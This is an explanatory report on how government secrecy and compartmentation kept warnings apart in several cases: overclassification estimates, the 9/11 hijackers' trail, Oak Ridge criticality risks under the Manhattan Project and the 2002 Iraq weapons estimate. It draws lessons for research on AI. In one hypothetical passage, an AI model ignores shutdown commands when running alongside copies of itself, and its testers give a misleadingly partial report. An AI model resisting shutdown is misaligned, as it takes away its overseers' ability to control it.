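The Moynihan Commission collected estimates of overclassification that ranged from almost nothing to about 90 percent. The National Security Archive reports a higher estimate, and its director, Thomas Blanton, cited another from the chairman of the 9/11 Commission in his testimony to Congress (Blanton, 2016, *Testimony of Thomas Blanton*).

| Who made the estimate | Share classified unnecessarily | Basis |
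|---|---|---|
| William Florence, retired Air Force classification official, early 1970s | 99% | Defense Department documents, under a strict reading of the rules |
| Staff of two House subcommittees, 1985 | About 90% | What would no longer qualify under a new system they proposed |
| ISOO, for over a decade up to 1997 | 1–10% | Judgement of the office that supervises the system |
| Defense Department Inspector General, 1995 | No significant problem | White paper on the department's own process |
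| Rodney McDaniel, former National Security Council official, 1990s | About 90% | Personal judgement |
| Thomas Kean, chairman of the 9/11 Commission, 2004 | 75% | The classified material he had read |

The estimates differ so much partly because they measure different things. One intelligence agency classified a memo inviting employees' relatives to a "family day" because the official who signed it worked under cover. An inspector could conclude that the memo followed the rules, since it contained a secret name. McDaniel would presumably have counted the classification as unnecessary, because the agency could have left the name out. The House staff went further and asked what would remain secret if the rules themselves changed.

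The people who made the estimates also had different interests and saw different documents. Supervisors of the system gave low estimates, while former officials, congressional staff and an outside investigator gave high ones. The Commission listed McDaniel's figure alongside the others and said that attempts at a precise figure might be futile. But Blanton, whose organisation campaigns for the release of records, told Congress that the Commission had given McDaniel's figure far more credence than the low estimates.

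Appeals and challenges provide firmer numbers, but the documents involved are not typical. According to Blanton, an interagency panel overruled agencies in more than 70 percent of the appeals it heard from people seeking declassification. Many of those documents were decades old, and requesters had thought them worth an appeal. Government employees can also challenge markings. They did so hundreds of times in fiscal year 2017 and succeeded in 8 percent of cases, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2018). Agencies rule first on challenges to their own markings, which may partly explain the lower rate.

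The government no longer publishes a total for classification decisions. ISOO last did so for fiscal year 2017, reporting 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones. *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (Lauren Harper, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) explains that ISOO stopped because the agencies' data were so poor. Aftergood (2006) put the total for 2004, a record at the time, at 15.6 million and noted that ISOO's annual report gave no way to tell how many of the decisions were unnecessary. Email may have inflated the 2017 figure. ISOO's inspectors recently found that hundreds of classified documents reported by one agency were mostly replies and forwarded messages.

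That inspection appears in the Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025). Inspectors visited five agencies, read 161 classified documents and found errors in 34 percent of them. The most common error was a missing list of sources, so this doesn't mean a third were overclassified. The inspectors also reviewed nine classification guides from the Commerce Department, the State Department and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and found faults in eight. Three guides gave no specific reasons for classifying information or left too much of the decision to the reader. Commerce's guides matter for AI because its Center for AI Standards and Innovation works with the companies that build frontier models.

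### What happened to the reforms

The Commission's main proposal was a law to govern classification. Moynihan and Helms introduced the Government Secrecy Act in the Senate in May 1997, and two other members of the Commission introduced an identical bill in the House. The bill would have required officials to show a "demonstrable need" for secrecy and weigh it against the benefit of disclosure, and it would have set time limits on most secrets. A Senate committee approved an amended version in June 1998, but the bill never became law.

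Aftergood doubted that a law would have helped. Majorities in both houses had recently voted against revealing the total intelligence budget, and he thought Congress might easily increase secrecy. He also pointed out that the Atomic Energy Act had long required continuous review of nuclear secrets for declassification, yet hundreds of millions of pages had piled up. This counts against the Commission's argument, because nuclear information was the main area where Congress had already legislated.

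Most of the other proposals had little effect, according to Blanton. The government eventually created the National Declassification Center that the Commission wanted, but gave it little power over the agencies. The CIA's director never issued the proposed directive to limit secrecy about intelligence sources and methods.

Reducing the number of people who can make original classification decisions has not solved the problem either. Derivative classification continued while the number of these officials fell from almost 60,000 in the early 1970s to fewer than 5,400 in 1995 and 1,661 in fiscal year 2024. Some of those who remained had not made an original classification decision in over a decade.

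Congress tried again with the Reducing Over-Classification Act of 2010, which followed the 9/11 Commission's criticism of poor information sharing. The Act told agencies to reduce overclassification and required their inspectors general to evaluate how they classified, but it did not define overclassification. The National Security Archive argued that the Act also missed the larger problem that many documents meet the official standards for classification but still should not be secret. Inspectors who check documents against those standards will not flag these documents.

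In June 2022 the National Security Council began overhauling the rules for classified and controlled information, but by the end of 2024 it had produced no new policies. A bipartisan Senate bill in 2024 also failed to become law. In 2025 the Public Interest Declassification Board, which advises the president, gained five members and made overclassification a focus of its monthly meetings, according to its *Annual Report to Congress* (2026). In August 2025 ISOO's director wrote to President Trump about "longstanding systemic issues of overclassification".

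## How did compartmentation keep warnings apart before 9/11?

On 11 September 2001, nineteen al Qaeda members hijacked four airliners and killed nearly 3,000 people. The CIA learned in January 2000 that one of the hijackers, Khalid al Mihdhar, had a US visa, and in March 2000 that another, Nawaf al Hazmi, had flown to Los Angeles. The FBI, which looks for terrorists inside the United States, did not learn either fact until August 2001, even though almost everybody involved had a security clearance.

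Congress and President Bush set up the 9/11 Commission in 2002 to find out what had gone wrong. Two years later, *How to Do It?*, a chapter of recommendations in the Commission's final report, concluded that security requirements "nurture overclassification and excessive compartmentation of information among agencies". Officials risked prosecution or discipline for sharing too much, but not for sharing too little. The Commission wanted agencies to replace their "need-to-know" culture of protecting information with a "need-to-share" culture of combining it.

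### The flaw in need to know

The need-to-know rule assumes that an official can tell in advance who will need a piece of information. The Commission objected that nobody can do this reliably. The value of a fact often depends on what the recipient already knows, and the official holding the fact doesn't know what that is. The recipient can't simply ask for the fact, because she would first have to know that it exists.

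The rule also rests on a judgement that leaks do more harm than wider sharing does good. The Commission thought this approach had suited the Cold War, when each agency could count Soviet tanks and missiles on its own and send the others finished reports. It worked badly against a few men who crossed several borders within two weeks. Even in the armed forces, many generals and admirals never had the clearances to read the papers on al Qaeda, which reached the Pentagon's Joint Staff in a red ziplock package, according to the 9/11 Commission's *Foresight—and Hindsight* (2004).

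### The trail of Mihdhar and Hazmi

The internal watchdogs of the Justice Department (DOJ) and the CIA, each called the Office of Inspector General (OIG), examined the case alongside the Commission. Their reports are the DOJ OIG's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of Intelligence Information* (2005) and the CIA OIG's *OIG Report on CIA Accountability With Respect to the 9/11 Attacks* (2005).

In December 1999, the NSA analysed communications linked to a suspected al Qaeda facility in the Middle East and learned that men called Khalid, Nawaf and Salem were planning to travel to Kuala Lumpur. It told both the CIA and the FBI. The NSA's database held enough information to identify Nawaf as Nawaf al Hazmi, but its analysts didn't look because the NSA saw its job as answering other agencies' requests, and no agency had asked it to identify him.

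In January 2000, the CIA learned that Khalid's full name was Khalid al Mihdhar and obtained a copy of his passport, which contained a US visa. An FBI agent on loan to the CIA's Bin Laden unit drafted a message to the FBI about the visa. That afternoon, on the instructions of the unit's deputy chief, a CIA desk officer added a note asking him to hold off "for now". The agent could not send the message without a supervisor's approval or pass on its contents by telephone. About three hours after adding her note, the desk officer told several CIA stations that the FBI already had the travel documents. Neither the CIA's inspector general nor the Justice Department's could confirm that it did. About a week later, the agent emailed the deputy chief to ask whether the message was "a no go", and the Justice Department's inspector general found no reply.

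Everyone involved told the investigators that they did not remember the message. The CIA OIG thought it had probably stalled because it was in the wrong format or needed editing. The Bin Laden unit sent more than 1,000 messages of this type between July 1999 and the attacks, most of them to the FBI, so there was no general ban on sharing such information with the FBI.

In March 2000, CIA officers in Bangkok reported that Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles on 15 January. Another office replied that it had read the cable "with interest". Nobody told the FBI or put the two men on the State Department's watchlist, although 50 to 60 people had read at least one of six CIA cables about their travel. The men were living in San Diego under their own names, and Hazmi was in the telephone directory.

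In January 2001, the FBI was investigating the bombing of the USS *Cole*, an American destroyer, in Yemen the previous October. An informant who worked with both the FBI and the CIA was shown photographs from the Kuala Lumpur meeting. He said he was 90 percent certain that one showed Khallad, the suspected organiser of the bombing. The identification connected Mihdhar to the FBI's case. An FBI agent attended most of the interview but did not speak the informant's language, and the CIA officer usually didn't translate. The officer recorded the identification in an internal CIA cable. CIA editors removed sources and methods from such cables before issuing reports to other agencies, and the identification did not appear in any report. The FBI's investigators assumed that the edited reports contained everything of substance, so they didn't ask to see the originals.

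In June 2001, analysts from the CIA and the FBI met the *Cole* investigators in New York. An FBI analyst showed them three of the photographs and named Mihdhar. She had also found the NSA's reports linking him to the facility in the Middle East, but markings on the reports barred her from sharing their contents with criminal investigators without permission. The New York agents knew that facility well from an earlier case, and the link would have made them very interested in Mihdhar. The NSA had sent the same information to their office 18 months earlier. A CIA analyst at the meeting knew about the visa and about Hazmi's flight. According to the 9/11 Commission, nobody asked him what he knew, and he later explained that he was not authorised to answer the FBI's questions about CIA information. Mihdhar received a new visa two days later and landed in New York on 4 July.

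In August 2001, an FBI analyst on loan to the CIA realised what the old cables meant while rereading them in her spare time. On 22 August, the immigration service told her that Mihdhar had entered the country in July. FBI headquarters asked New York to find him but labelled the request "Routine", which allowed 30 days, and kept the experienced *Cole* investigators out of the search. New York gave the job to one agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead, and he asked the Los Angeles office for help on 11 September.

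### Secrecy, the legal wall and management

"The wall", a set of restrictions on passing intelligence to criminal investigators and prosecutors, kept the *Cole* investigators out of the search. It grew out of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, which lets a special court authorise wiretaps to gather foreign intelligence. Officials worried that judges would reject evidence if prosecutors appeared to be using these wiretaps to avoid the stricter rules for criminal cases. In 1995 the Justice Department issued procedures for contacts between the two sides, and many FBI staff came to believe that they could hardly share anything. The restrictions depended on why the government had gathered the information, so higher clearances would not have helped the agents. But the wall did not apply in August 2001. The agents could have looked for Mihdhar under their existing criminal case,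 and the NSA had approved giving them its information. The Commission found that everyone involved was confused about the rules.

Secrecy rules did harm earlier. They required the FBI agent at the CIA to get approval for his message, kept the FBI out of the CIA's internal cables, and gave the CIA analyst in New York a reason to stay silent. Another rule, originator control, requires an agency to ask the agency that produced intelligence before passing it on. The FBI analyst thought this rule prevented her from leaving the photographs with the New York agents, who might have shown them to a suspect held in Yemen. The CIA official who had supplied the photographs later told investigators that the analyst could have distributed them within the FBI. Yemeni officials had had copies since January.

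Compartmentation also made information physically hard to use. Agents in New York could not handle compartmented material at their desks, and one squad of up to 25 people shared a single secure telephone. The FBI's main case system could not store compartmented information or anything above Secret. A CIA employee told two FBI supervisors about the Kuala Lumpur meeting in January 2000, apparently without mentioning the visa, but the FBI kept no record that its investigators could search later.

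But no secrecy rule stopped the CIA from putting the two men on the watchlist. Its Counterterrorist Center had reminded every field office about watchlisting less than a month before Mihdhar reached Malaysia. The CIA OIG blamed the failure on excessive workload, unclear responsibilities and mismanagement. Access to the CIA's cables also achieved little by itself. Four FBI employees in the Bin Laden unit could read them, and each opened at least one document that mentioned the visa. Some of their CIA colleagues assumed the four were looking out for anything the FBI needed, but the four didn't think this was their job.

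The Commission therefore thought the label "information sharing" was too narrow because it described "the symptoms, not the disease". In the Commission's view, the underlying problem was that nobody was in charge of the case, with the power to draw on every agency's information and assign the work. It compared the agencies to hospital specialists who order tests and prescribe drugs without an attending physician. This diagnosis seems right for the watchlist and the "Routine" search. It is less convincing for the identification of Khallad, because an FBI manager could not have acted on a cable that the FBI never saw.

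Better sharing might not have prevented the attacks. The Commission thought investigators would have needed luck as well as skill to find the two men in late August, and that watchlisting alone would probably not have stopped the plot, since al Qaeda replaced operatives who couldn't enter the country. It also warned that the important clues are much easier to pick out afterwards.

### From need to know to need to share

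The first reform removed the wall between intelligence and criminal investigators. Congress loosened the rules in the USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001, and a special appeals court upheld the change a year later.

The 9/11 Commission proposed that authors separate the facts in each report from the sources and methods behind them, and first issue the most shareable version that still made sense. Readers could then ask for more detail, and the system would record who had seen it. Agencies would keep their own databases but let staff elsewhere in government search them.

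Congress adopted part of this in December 2004. It created a Director of National Intelligence to oversee the agencies, and an "Information Sharing Environment" to carry terrorism information between federal agencies, local police and private companies. Three months later, a presidential commission on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction (the WMD Commission) reported in its chapter *Information Sharing* that agencies had launched more than 100 sharing initiatives since the attacks, but that those that collected intelligence still behaved as if they owned it. The manager of the new system had a two-year term and no control over budgets. The WMD Commission disliked the word "sharing" because it implied that the collecting agency had a choice, and suggested "information access" instead. It also wanted a catalogue listing which restricted files existed and whom to ask for them. That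 would help with the hardest part of the need-to-know problem by letting analysts ask for files they hadn't known about. A 2009 directive from the Director of National Intelligence required agencies to make much of their intelligence discoverable in this way.

These reforms gave more cleared people access to secrets but did not reduce the number of secrets. Steven Aftergood pointed out in the Center for American Progress' *9/11 Commission Puts Spotlight on Secrecy* that agencies made over 14 million classification decisions in 2003, 25 percent more than the year before. He hoped that publishing the total intelligence budget, as the 9/11 Commission had recommended, would lead officials to reconsider other inherited secrets. The government has published the total since 2007, but overclassification has continued.

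### What wider access cost

Chelsea Manning was a junior Army intelligence analyst in Iraq with access to SIPRNet, a network for information classified up to Secret that hundreds of thousands of people could use. The State Department had put diplomatic cables on it, partly so that other agencies could read them. In 2010 Manning copied more than 700,000 documents, including about 250,000 cables and a large number of military reports from Iraq and Afghanistan, and gave them to WikiLeaks. She took many of them out on a rewritable CD.

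The State Department promptly disconnected its cable database from SIPRNet. The Pentagon disabled CD writing on most of its classified computers, and in 2011 President Obama ordered agencies to set up programmes to detect insider threats. The WMD Commission had suggested similar safeguards in 2005, including terminals that could not write to a CD and software that flagged unusual behaviour, but the agencies had widened access without them. Robert Gates, the Secretary of Defense, called the foreign policy consequences of the cables' release "fairly modest", though other officials feared for people named in the documents.

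Jack Teixeira's leak came after those reforms. He maintained computer networks for the Massachusetts Air National Guard, a job that gave him a Top Secret clearance and access to a network carrying compartmented intelligence. From 2022 he posted secrets, including assessments of Ukraine's air defences, in chat groups on Discord. The FBI arrested him in April 2023, and a judge later sentenced him to 15 years in prison. The Air Force's inspector general found that supervisors had caught him looking at intelligence unrelated to his job but had not fully reported it. His unit had also given technical staff intelligence briefings to explain the purpose of their work, which made it harder to tell which intelligence they did not need to know. The Pentagon responded by cutting distribution lists, tightening control of its secure rooms and ordering closer monitoring of users.

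Manning could copy documents in bulk, and Teixeira could read intelligence unrelated to his job of maintaining a network. Neither leak discredits letting analysts search another agency's files, but agencies responded to both by narrowing access for everybody, including people who had used it properly.

### Intelligence and research

The Commission's objection to the need-to-know principle applies at least as strongly to research. The CIA could have guessed that the FBI would want to know about a suspected terrorist with a US visa, but a scientist who discovers an odd pattern inside a model often has no idea who will need the result. That person may work in another field or still be a student. As with the edited CIA reports, someone who reads a shortened finding may not realise that something important is missing.

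In other respects, research differs from intelligence work. The FBI had little chance of learning about Hazmi's flight to Los Angeles if the CIA withheld it, whereas a second research group can often rediscover a scientific result, though it may take months and cost a lot. Many findings also involve no informant whose life depends on secrecy. Research usually doesn't have or need one manager to assign each lead, because scientists publish and let others decide what is useful. The reforms after 2001 do little to help with that kind of sharing, because they opened databases mainly to officials and others the government had approved.

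## How did Manhattan Project secrecy put workers at Oak Ridge at risk?

The Manhattan Project had one person in charge of the whole job, which the 9/11 Commission found the intelligence agencies lacked. General Leslie Groves of the US Army took over in September 1942, and according to the Nuclear Museum in Albuquerque, he alone knew about the entire project. Yet chemists at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, were preparing to handle enriched uranium without knowing that it could start a chain reaction in a tank of water. Physicists at Los Alamos, New Mexico, knew this, but secrecy rules kept them from telling the chemists.

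### Groves's rule

Groves called his system compartmentalization. He writes in his memoir, *Now It Can Be Told*, that people were to understand their own part of the work and "nothing more" (extracted in Isegoria's *We made certain that each member of the project thoroughly understood his part*, 2025). Nobody could travel between sites without his permission.

At Oak Ridge the Army built factories to separate uranium-235, which readily sustains a chain reaction, from the far more common uranium-238. Workers learned only what their tasks required and could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors. In 1943 Bill Wilcox, a young chemist, joined the company that ran the Y-12 plant. In an interview held by the Nuclear Museum, he recalled that the company recruited him for a "Secret, secret, secret!" project without telling him where it was. He and his colleagues faced imprisonment if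 they called uranium anything but its codename, Tuballoy. Many workers knew less than he did, including the young women at the control panels of Y-12's separating machines, who watched needles and turned knobs without knowing what the machines produced.

Groves thought the rule improved security, because a disloyal worker could give away only a fragment, and concentration, because it made people "stick to their knitting". He had some evidence for the second point. Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who ran the project's daily business under Groves, recalled a contest in which the young women produced more than the scientists who had developed the machines, because the scientists kept stopping to find out why a needle had moved.

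At Los Alamos, by contrast, where the project designed the bombs, one group worked faster after learning what its work was for. In *Los Alamos From Below*, a 1975 talk, the physicist Richard Feynman described Army technicians who ran calculations on punched-card machines without being told what the numbers meant. They finished three problems in nine months. After J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, got permission for Feynman to explain the work, they finished nine problems in three months and invented better methods. Feynman credited only the explanation, but he had also just replaced a leader who had stopped supervising, and the group had learned to run several problems at once. Still, the technicians could hardly have devised some of their shortcuts without understanding the calculation. Knowing the purpose probably matters little to somebody who keeps a needle in place, but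 a good deal to somebody whose job includes noticing that something is wrong.

Oppenheimer had already loosened compartmentation for his own scientists. They were used to discussing their work freely and had rebelled against the rule, so he held a weekly colloquium on the laboratory's problems. Groves complained that it covered too much of the project. The two men agreed to admit scientists but not technicians, and Groves still banned discussion of engineering details at Oak Ridge. Even a Los Alamos physicist who learned a great deal about the bomb could therefore know very little about how the factories stored its ingredients.

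### Why water makes uranium more dangerous

A nucleus of uranium-235 can split when a neutron hits it, releasing energy and two or three more neutrons. If at least one of these, on average, splits another nucleus, the reaction sustains itself. In a small piece of uranium, too many neutrons escape through the surface for this to happen. The smallest amount that can sustain a reaction, called the critical mass, depends on the conditions.

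One of those conditions is the neutrons' speed. Neutrons released by fission move very fast, and a fast neutron is much less likely than a slow one to split a uranium-235 nucleus. Water contains hydrogen, whose nucleus weighs almost the same as a neutron. A neutron that hits one loses about half its energy on average, much as a billiard ball slows down when it strikes another. After about twenty collisions, the neutron is so slow that a uranium-235 nucleus is hundreds of times more likely to capture it and split. Uranium dissolved in water can therefore sustain a chain reaction in a much smaller amount than dry metal can. Feynman first said it took a tenth as much, then corrected this to a hundredth.

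The burst of radiation from such a reaction could kill people standing nearby. The reaction would be unlikely to destroy a town, because the solution would heat up and push itself apart.

According to Feynman, the Army had considered the danger. Its officers knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed and that the plant would never hold that much purified material, so they concluded that an accident was impossible. They did not know that the figure did not apply to uranium in water.

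### The visits to Oak Ridge

According to Feynman, a different problem brought the trouble to light. Chemists at Oak Ridge kept mismeasuring how much uranium-235 their samples contained, despite written instructions from Los Alamos. Emilio Segrè, a Los Alamos physicist, said he would have to go and watch them. The Army objected that its policy was to keep all Los Alamos information in one place, but Segrè insisted and went.

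As he walked through the plant, he saw workers wheeling a large container of green uranium solution. He asked whether they would handle the purified uranium in the same way. They said they would, and he asked whether it would explode. The question alarmed them, and the Army took their alarm as proof that nobody should have told them anything.

Oppenheimer telegraphed Segrè to go through the entire plant and note where uranium would collect. Meanwhile, two groups at Los Alamos calculated how much could safely collect in one place. The physicist Robert Christy's group worked on uranium in solution, and Feynman's worked on dry powder in boxes. Christy was supposed to take the results to Oak Ridge, but he caught pneumonia, so Feynman went instead.

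Feynman thought the situation was worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed boxes stacked in one room but not the boxes on the other side of the wall. Neutrons pass through walls, so two stacks that are safe separately can be dangerous together.

Before Feynman left for Oak Ridge, Oppenheimer named the technically able people who had to attend the meeting there. If they were missing, Feynman was to say that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety. They came, but the officer escorting Feynman passed on an order from the colonel in charge to tell the staff what to do without explaining how neutrons worked.

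Feynman replied that people could not obey rules they did not understand. He then used Oppenheimer's sentence, which made accepting responsibility conditional on a full explanation. The colonel asked for five minutes, went to the window to think, and agreed.

Feynman explained how neutrons behave and said the staff could add cadmium, a metal that absorbs neutrons, to the solutions and keep the boxes further apart. The engineers then set up small groups to make their own calculations and began redesigning the plant that would handle the separated uranium. A few months later they asked Feynman to check the drawings for the new design, in which they had tried to ensure that no single stuck valve could make uranium build up. Feynman was unsure what one symbol meant, so he pointed at it and asked what would happen if that valve stuck. The engineers traced the pipes and found that he had hit on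 a real fault, which he put down to sensational luck.

### How much of the story holds up?

Segrè remembered the first visit differently. By his account, Oppenheimer sent him to Oak Ridge at short notice because nobody had checked whether the chemical process could collect enough uranium to start a chain reaction. He took Richard Dodson, who led the radiochemistry group at Los Alamos. They inspected the plant where chemists purified uranium from Y-12's separating machines, found several dangerous places and had them fixed. He recalled that they had orders not to reveal secrets, but that he thought bending the rules was better than a nuclear accident.

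Segrè is the better witness to that visit because he was there. Feynman was not, and he was entertaining an audience when he told the story some thirty years later. Both men said that the plant was dangerous, that the local chemists had not considered the danger, and that Los Alamos had to intervene. Both also blamed compartmentation for the chemists' ignorance. But in Feynman's account Los Alamos found the danger by accident, while visiting for another reason, whereas Segrè's implies that somebody at Los Alamos had thought to check. Neither man dated the visit, but it was probably in 1944, because Y-12 began delivering enriched uranium early that year.

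Feynman is the only source for the green liquid, the Army's complaint about alarming the staff, the colonel's five minutes, the stuck valve and the meeting. His account of the meeting matters most here because it is the only evidence that an officer tried to withhold the explanation even after the danger was known.

Feynman also claimed that people at Oak Ridge "had never heard of any of it", which was not true of the whole site. Snell and Weinberg (1964), in *History and accomplishments of the Oak Ridge graphite reactor*, recount that a reactor at Oak Ridge's Clinton Laboratories first sustained a chain reaction on 4 November 1943. Even its operators had misjudged the critical mass, and the reaction began hours before their directors expected it. Clinton's scientists also advised K-25, a separate plant that enriched uranium as a gas. In letters to a nuclear engineering journal that discussed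 this work, *Comments on the "Weinberg" Issue* (Callihan and Snell, 1985), Dixon Callihan was "confident" that K-25's designers had recognised the danger early. But he cited no document from the design period, and Y-12's *Oak Ridge Critical Experiment Facility (Building 9213)* dates the start of his own work on the problem to late 1945.

The letters concern K-25, so they don't contradict what Segrè found among the chemists at Y-12. They make the failure at Y-12 look worse, because the warning came from a laboratory more than a thousand miles away even though people who understood chain reactions worked within a few miles of the plant.

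Feynman exaggerated again when he said that no information passed between Los Alamos and Oak Ridge. *Chemistry and Metallurgy*, a chapter of the official history of Los Alamos, describes regular contact about how Oak Ridge processed its uranium and measured its uranium-235 content, because Los Alamos wanted to know what it would be receiving. But this contact didn't require anyone to ask how much uranium was in a tank before shipment.

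### A danger neither side could see

The physicists at Los Alamos knew how little uranium could start a chain reaction in water, but they had not seen the tanks and boxes at Y-12. The plant's chemists, who knew where every tank stood, were unaware that the contents could react, so neither group had a reason to raise the alarm.

The Army officers dealt with both sites, but they had a single figure without the conditions under which it applied. They were in much the same position as the FBI investigators who trusted the CIA's edited reports before 9/11.

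Oak Ridge was in one respect a harder case than 9/11. An FBI agent with access could have read the CIA's cable about Hazmi's flight, but no document at Los Alamos or Oak Ridge stated that the tanks at Y-12 were dangerous, because nobody had yet considered the physics and the plant's layout together. Somebody who understood neutron physics had to walk through the plant to find the problem, which a catalogue of files like the one the WMD Commission wanted would not have revealed.

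Quist lists wrong decisions among the harms of classification, because need-to-know rules can keep relevant information from the people making them. The chemists at Y-12 did not even realise that there was a decision to make.

The same thing could happen with a classified AI model. A testing team might learn that the model ignores shutdown commands when it works alongside copies of itself. Another agency might plan to run twenty copies together and see no reason to ask about it. If the testers told the agency only that the model had passed its shutdown test, and not that they had tested one copy at a time, they would repeat the Army's mistake with the critical mass.

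Giving the staff rules without reasons, as the colonel first instructed, would have revealed less, and a worker can keep two boxes apart without knowing any physics. But rules cover only the situations their writer has foreseen, and the engineers were about to design a plant that Feynman had never seen. Once they understood the danger, they could look for it themselves. If Feynman's story about the valve is true, they still needed an outsider to check their work.

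People who understood the danger could still have accidents. Louis Slotin, who had helped start the Oak Ridge reactor and knew the danger as well as anybody, died in 1946 after an experiment at Los Alamos went critical. Callihan had trained there with him, stacking nuclear material by hand, and later designed a facility at K-25 where people ran experiments from behind shielding. In 1958, when the basic physics was no longer secret, uranium solution leaked into a drum at Y-12 and started a chain reaction that irradiated eight workers. Y-12's chemists needed equipment and procedures that allowed for mistakes, as well as an explanation of the danger.

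### Did the secrecy work?

The Manhattan Project's success is weak evidence for compartmentation. The project produced a working bomb less than three years after Groves took charge. In Los Alamos National Laboratory's *80 years of nuclear secrets* (2023), Diana Hollis, who ran the laboratory's classification office, credits that success to "a true classification culture". Secrecy in general may well have helped, and Germany apparently never learned how far the Americans had got. But Groves accepted the most open discussion at Los Alamos, which had some of the hardest scientific problems.

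Groves's defenders can also point out that the rule was relaxed in time, and that no chain-reaction accident occurred at Oak Ridge during the war. The Nuclear Museum's *Safety* (2014) describes worker protection as an important priority in a project full of toxic chemicals, high voltages and explosives. If Feynman's account is accurate, a colonel set aside a basic security rule within five minutes of hearing a good reason. Few of the officials who handled the Mihdhar case moved that fast, and a single chain of command probably helped the colonel do so.

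Yet the exception depended on unplanned circumstances. Oppenheimer had enough standing to threaten to refuse responsibility, and the plant had not yet accumulated much enriched uranium. A junior chemist at Y-12 could not have asked for an exception, because she would not have known what to ask about. The episode is known mainly because two famous physicists liked to tell stories about their lives, so other near misses may have gone unrecorded.

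Compartmentation also did badly against Soviet espionage. Wellerstein (2015), in *Why spy?*, notes that Groves's security force listened to telephone calls and read mail at Los Alamos but caught no spies there. Historians now know of four: Klaus Fuchs, Theodore Hall, David Greenglass and Oscar Seborer. They confirmed that Seborer was a spy only months before Los Alamos National Laboratory (2020) told his story in its magazine. Physical security had gaps as well. Feynman found he could pull secret papers out through the bottom of the laboratory's locked wooden cabinets.

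Compartments did little to contain Fuchs, a trusted physicist whose own work took him from one to another. He worked in New York on the process used at K-25 before he moved to Los Alamos in 1944. He gave the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, while Greenglass, a machinist, could give them only crude sketches. Groves could have answered that he had relaxed the need-to-know rule at Los Alamos, where Fuchs took part in the open discussions. But even a strict rule would have let Fuchs see much of what he passed on, because he worked on the bomb's theory.

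The strongest evidence for Groves's caution comes from Oak Ridge. George Koval, a Soviet military intelligence agent, monitored radiation there as an Army technician. Safety staff have to go wherever the hazard might be, so his job took him through much of the site. He returned to the Soviet Union in 1948, before American investigators identified him.

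## How did secrecy shield the Iraq weapons estimate from challenge?

In October 2002, five months before the United States invaded Iraq, American intelligence agencies concluded that Saddam Hussein had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding his nuclear programme. They were wrong on all three counts. Unlike the chemists at Oak Ridge, who had not known there was anything to question, government experts with the right knowledge did object, but they did so inside a secret system and lost the argument.

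### The October 2002 estimate

A National Intelligence Estimate is the agencies' joint written judgement on a question. Members of the Senate Intelligence Committee requested this one in September 2002, during the debate about going to war. The agencies usually take several months over an estimate, but they wrote this one in about three weeks.

In the declassified *Key Judgments* (2002), most agencies judged with moderate confidence that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme and would probably have a weapon by 2007 to 2009, even without buying nuclear material abroad. They judged with high confidence that "all key aspects" of Iraq's biological weapons programme were active, and that Iraq could make the agents in mobile plants that inspectors would struggle to find.

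After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, a team the United States sent to look for the weapons, concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had probably destroyed its biological agents in 1991 and 1992. The team found no mobile weapons plants or large chemical stocks. According to the WMD Commission's *Case Study* (2005), almost the only thing the agencies got right was that Iraq had missiles with a longer range than the United Nations allowed.

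### The aluminium tubes

The nuclear judgement depended mainly on aluminium tubes. In 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy tens of thousands of tubes, 81 millimetres across and made of a high-strength alloy, and they obtained samples from a shipment seized on its way to Iraq. The agencies had to judge whether Iraq wanted the tubes for rockets or for gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas so fast that the heavier uranium-238 collects near the wall and leaves gas richer in uranium-235 nearer the centre.

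CIA analysts decided that the tubes were for centrifuges. They argued that the alloy, price and tight manufacturing tolerances went far beyond what a rocket needed, and that the dimensions resembled those of older centrifuge designs. The Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the government's authority on conventional weapons, supported them, judging that the tubes were very unlikely to be rocket casings.

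The Energy Department, whose laboratories knew most about centrifuges, agreed that Iraq could use the tubes to enrich uranium but doubted that it meant to. Its experts had several objections:

- The tubes were too narrow and their walls too thick. A prototype that Iraq had built before 1991 could separate four to five times as much uranium. With these tubes, Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 machines to make one bomb a year.
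- Iraq would have had to modify the tubes substantially, so it made little sense to demand such precise manufacture.
- The alloy and dimensions exactly matched those of a rocket, the Nasser 81, that Iraq had declared to international inspectors in 1996.
- The price was ordinary. Iraq was paying up to $17.50 a tube, and an American manufacturer quoted $19.27, though for tubes with looser tolerances.

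The State Department's intelligence bureau accepted this analysis and added that Iraq wanted a very large number of tubes, had tested them in ways that didn't suggest centrifuges, and had made unusually little effort to hide the purchase.

Poor circulation of secret documents contributed to the Army center's mistake. The Energy Department had distributed a classified assessment in August 2001 that gave the dimensions of the Nasser 81, but the center's two main rocket analysts said they never received it and had no access to the inspectors' records. They called the tolerances excessive without knowing what tolerances the Iraqi rocket or comparable American rockets required. Their opinion made the CIA more confident.

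The CIA had less excuse. One of its officers suggested obtaining the specifications of the Medusa, an Italian rocket that Iraq had apparently copied. No secrecy rule prevented this, but the agency rejected the idea in early September 2002 because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges.

### The classified and public versions

Officials who read the classified estimate could see that agencies disagreed. The Energy Department's doubts appeared in parentheses among the key judgements, and the State Department's dissent followed in full. George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, later told the New York Times that "alternative views were shared" with the administration.

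The public got less. In early October the CIA released an unclassified white paper on the same subject. The Australian Parliament later published the classified key judgements with the words missing from the public version underlined. The main differences on the nuclear programme were these:

| Subject | Classified key judgements | Public white paper |
|---|---|---|
| Restarting the programme | The view of "most agencies", with the State Department's dissent | The view of most analysts, without the State Department's dissent |
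| Purpose of the tubes | Energy and State Departments named as doubters | "Some" unnamed specialists thought they were for conventional weapons |
| Gaps in the evidence | "We lack specific information on many key aspects" | No such admission, only a statement that Iraq hid much of its work |

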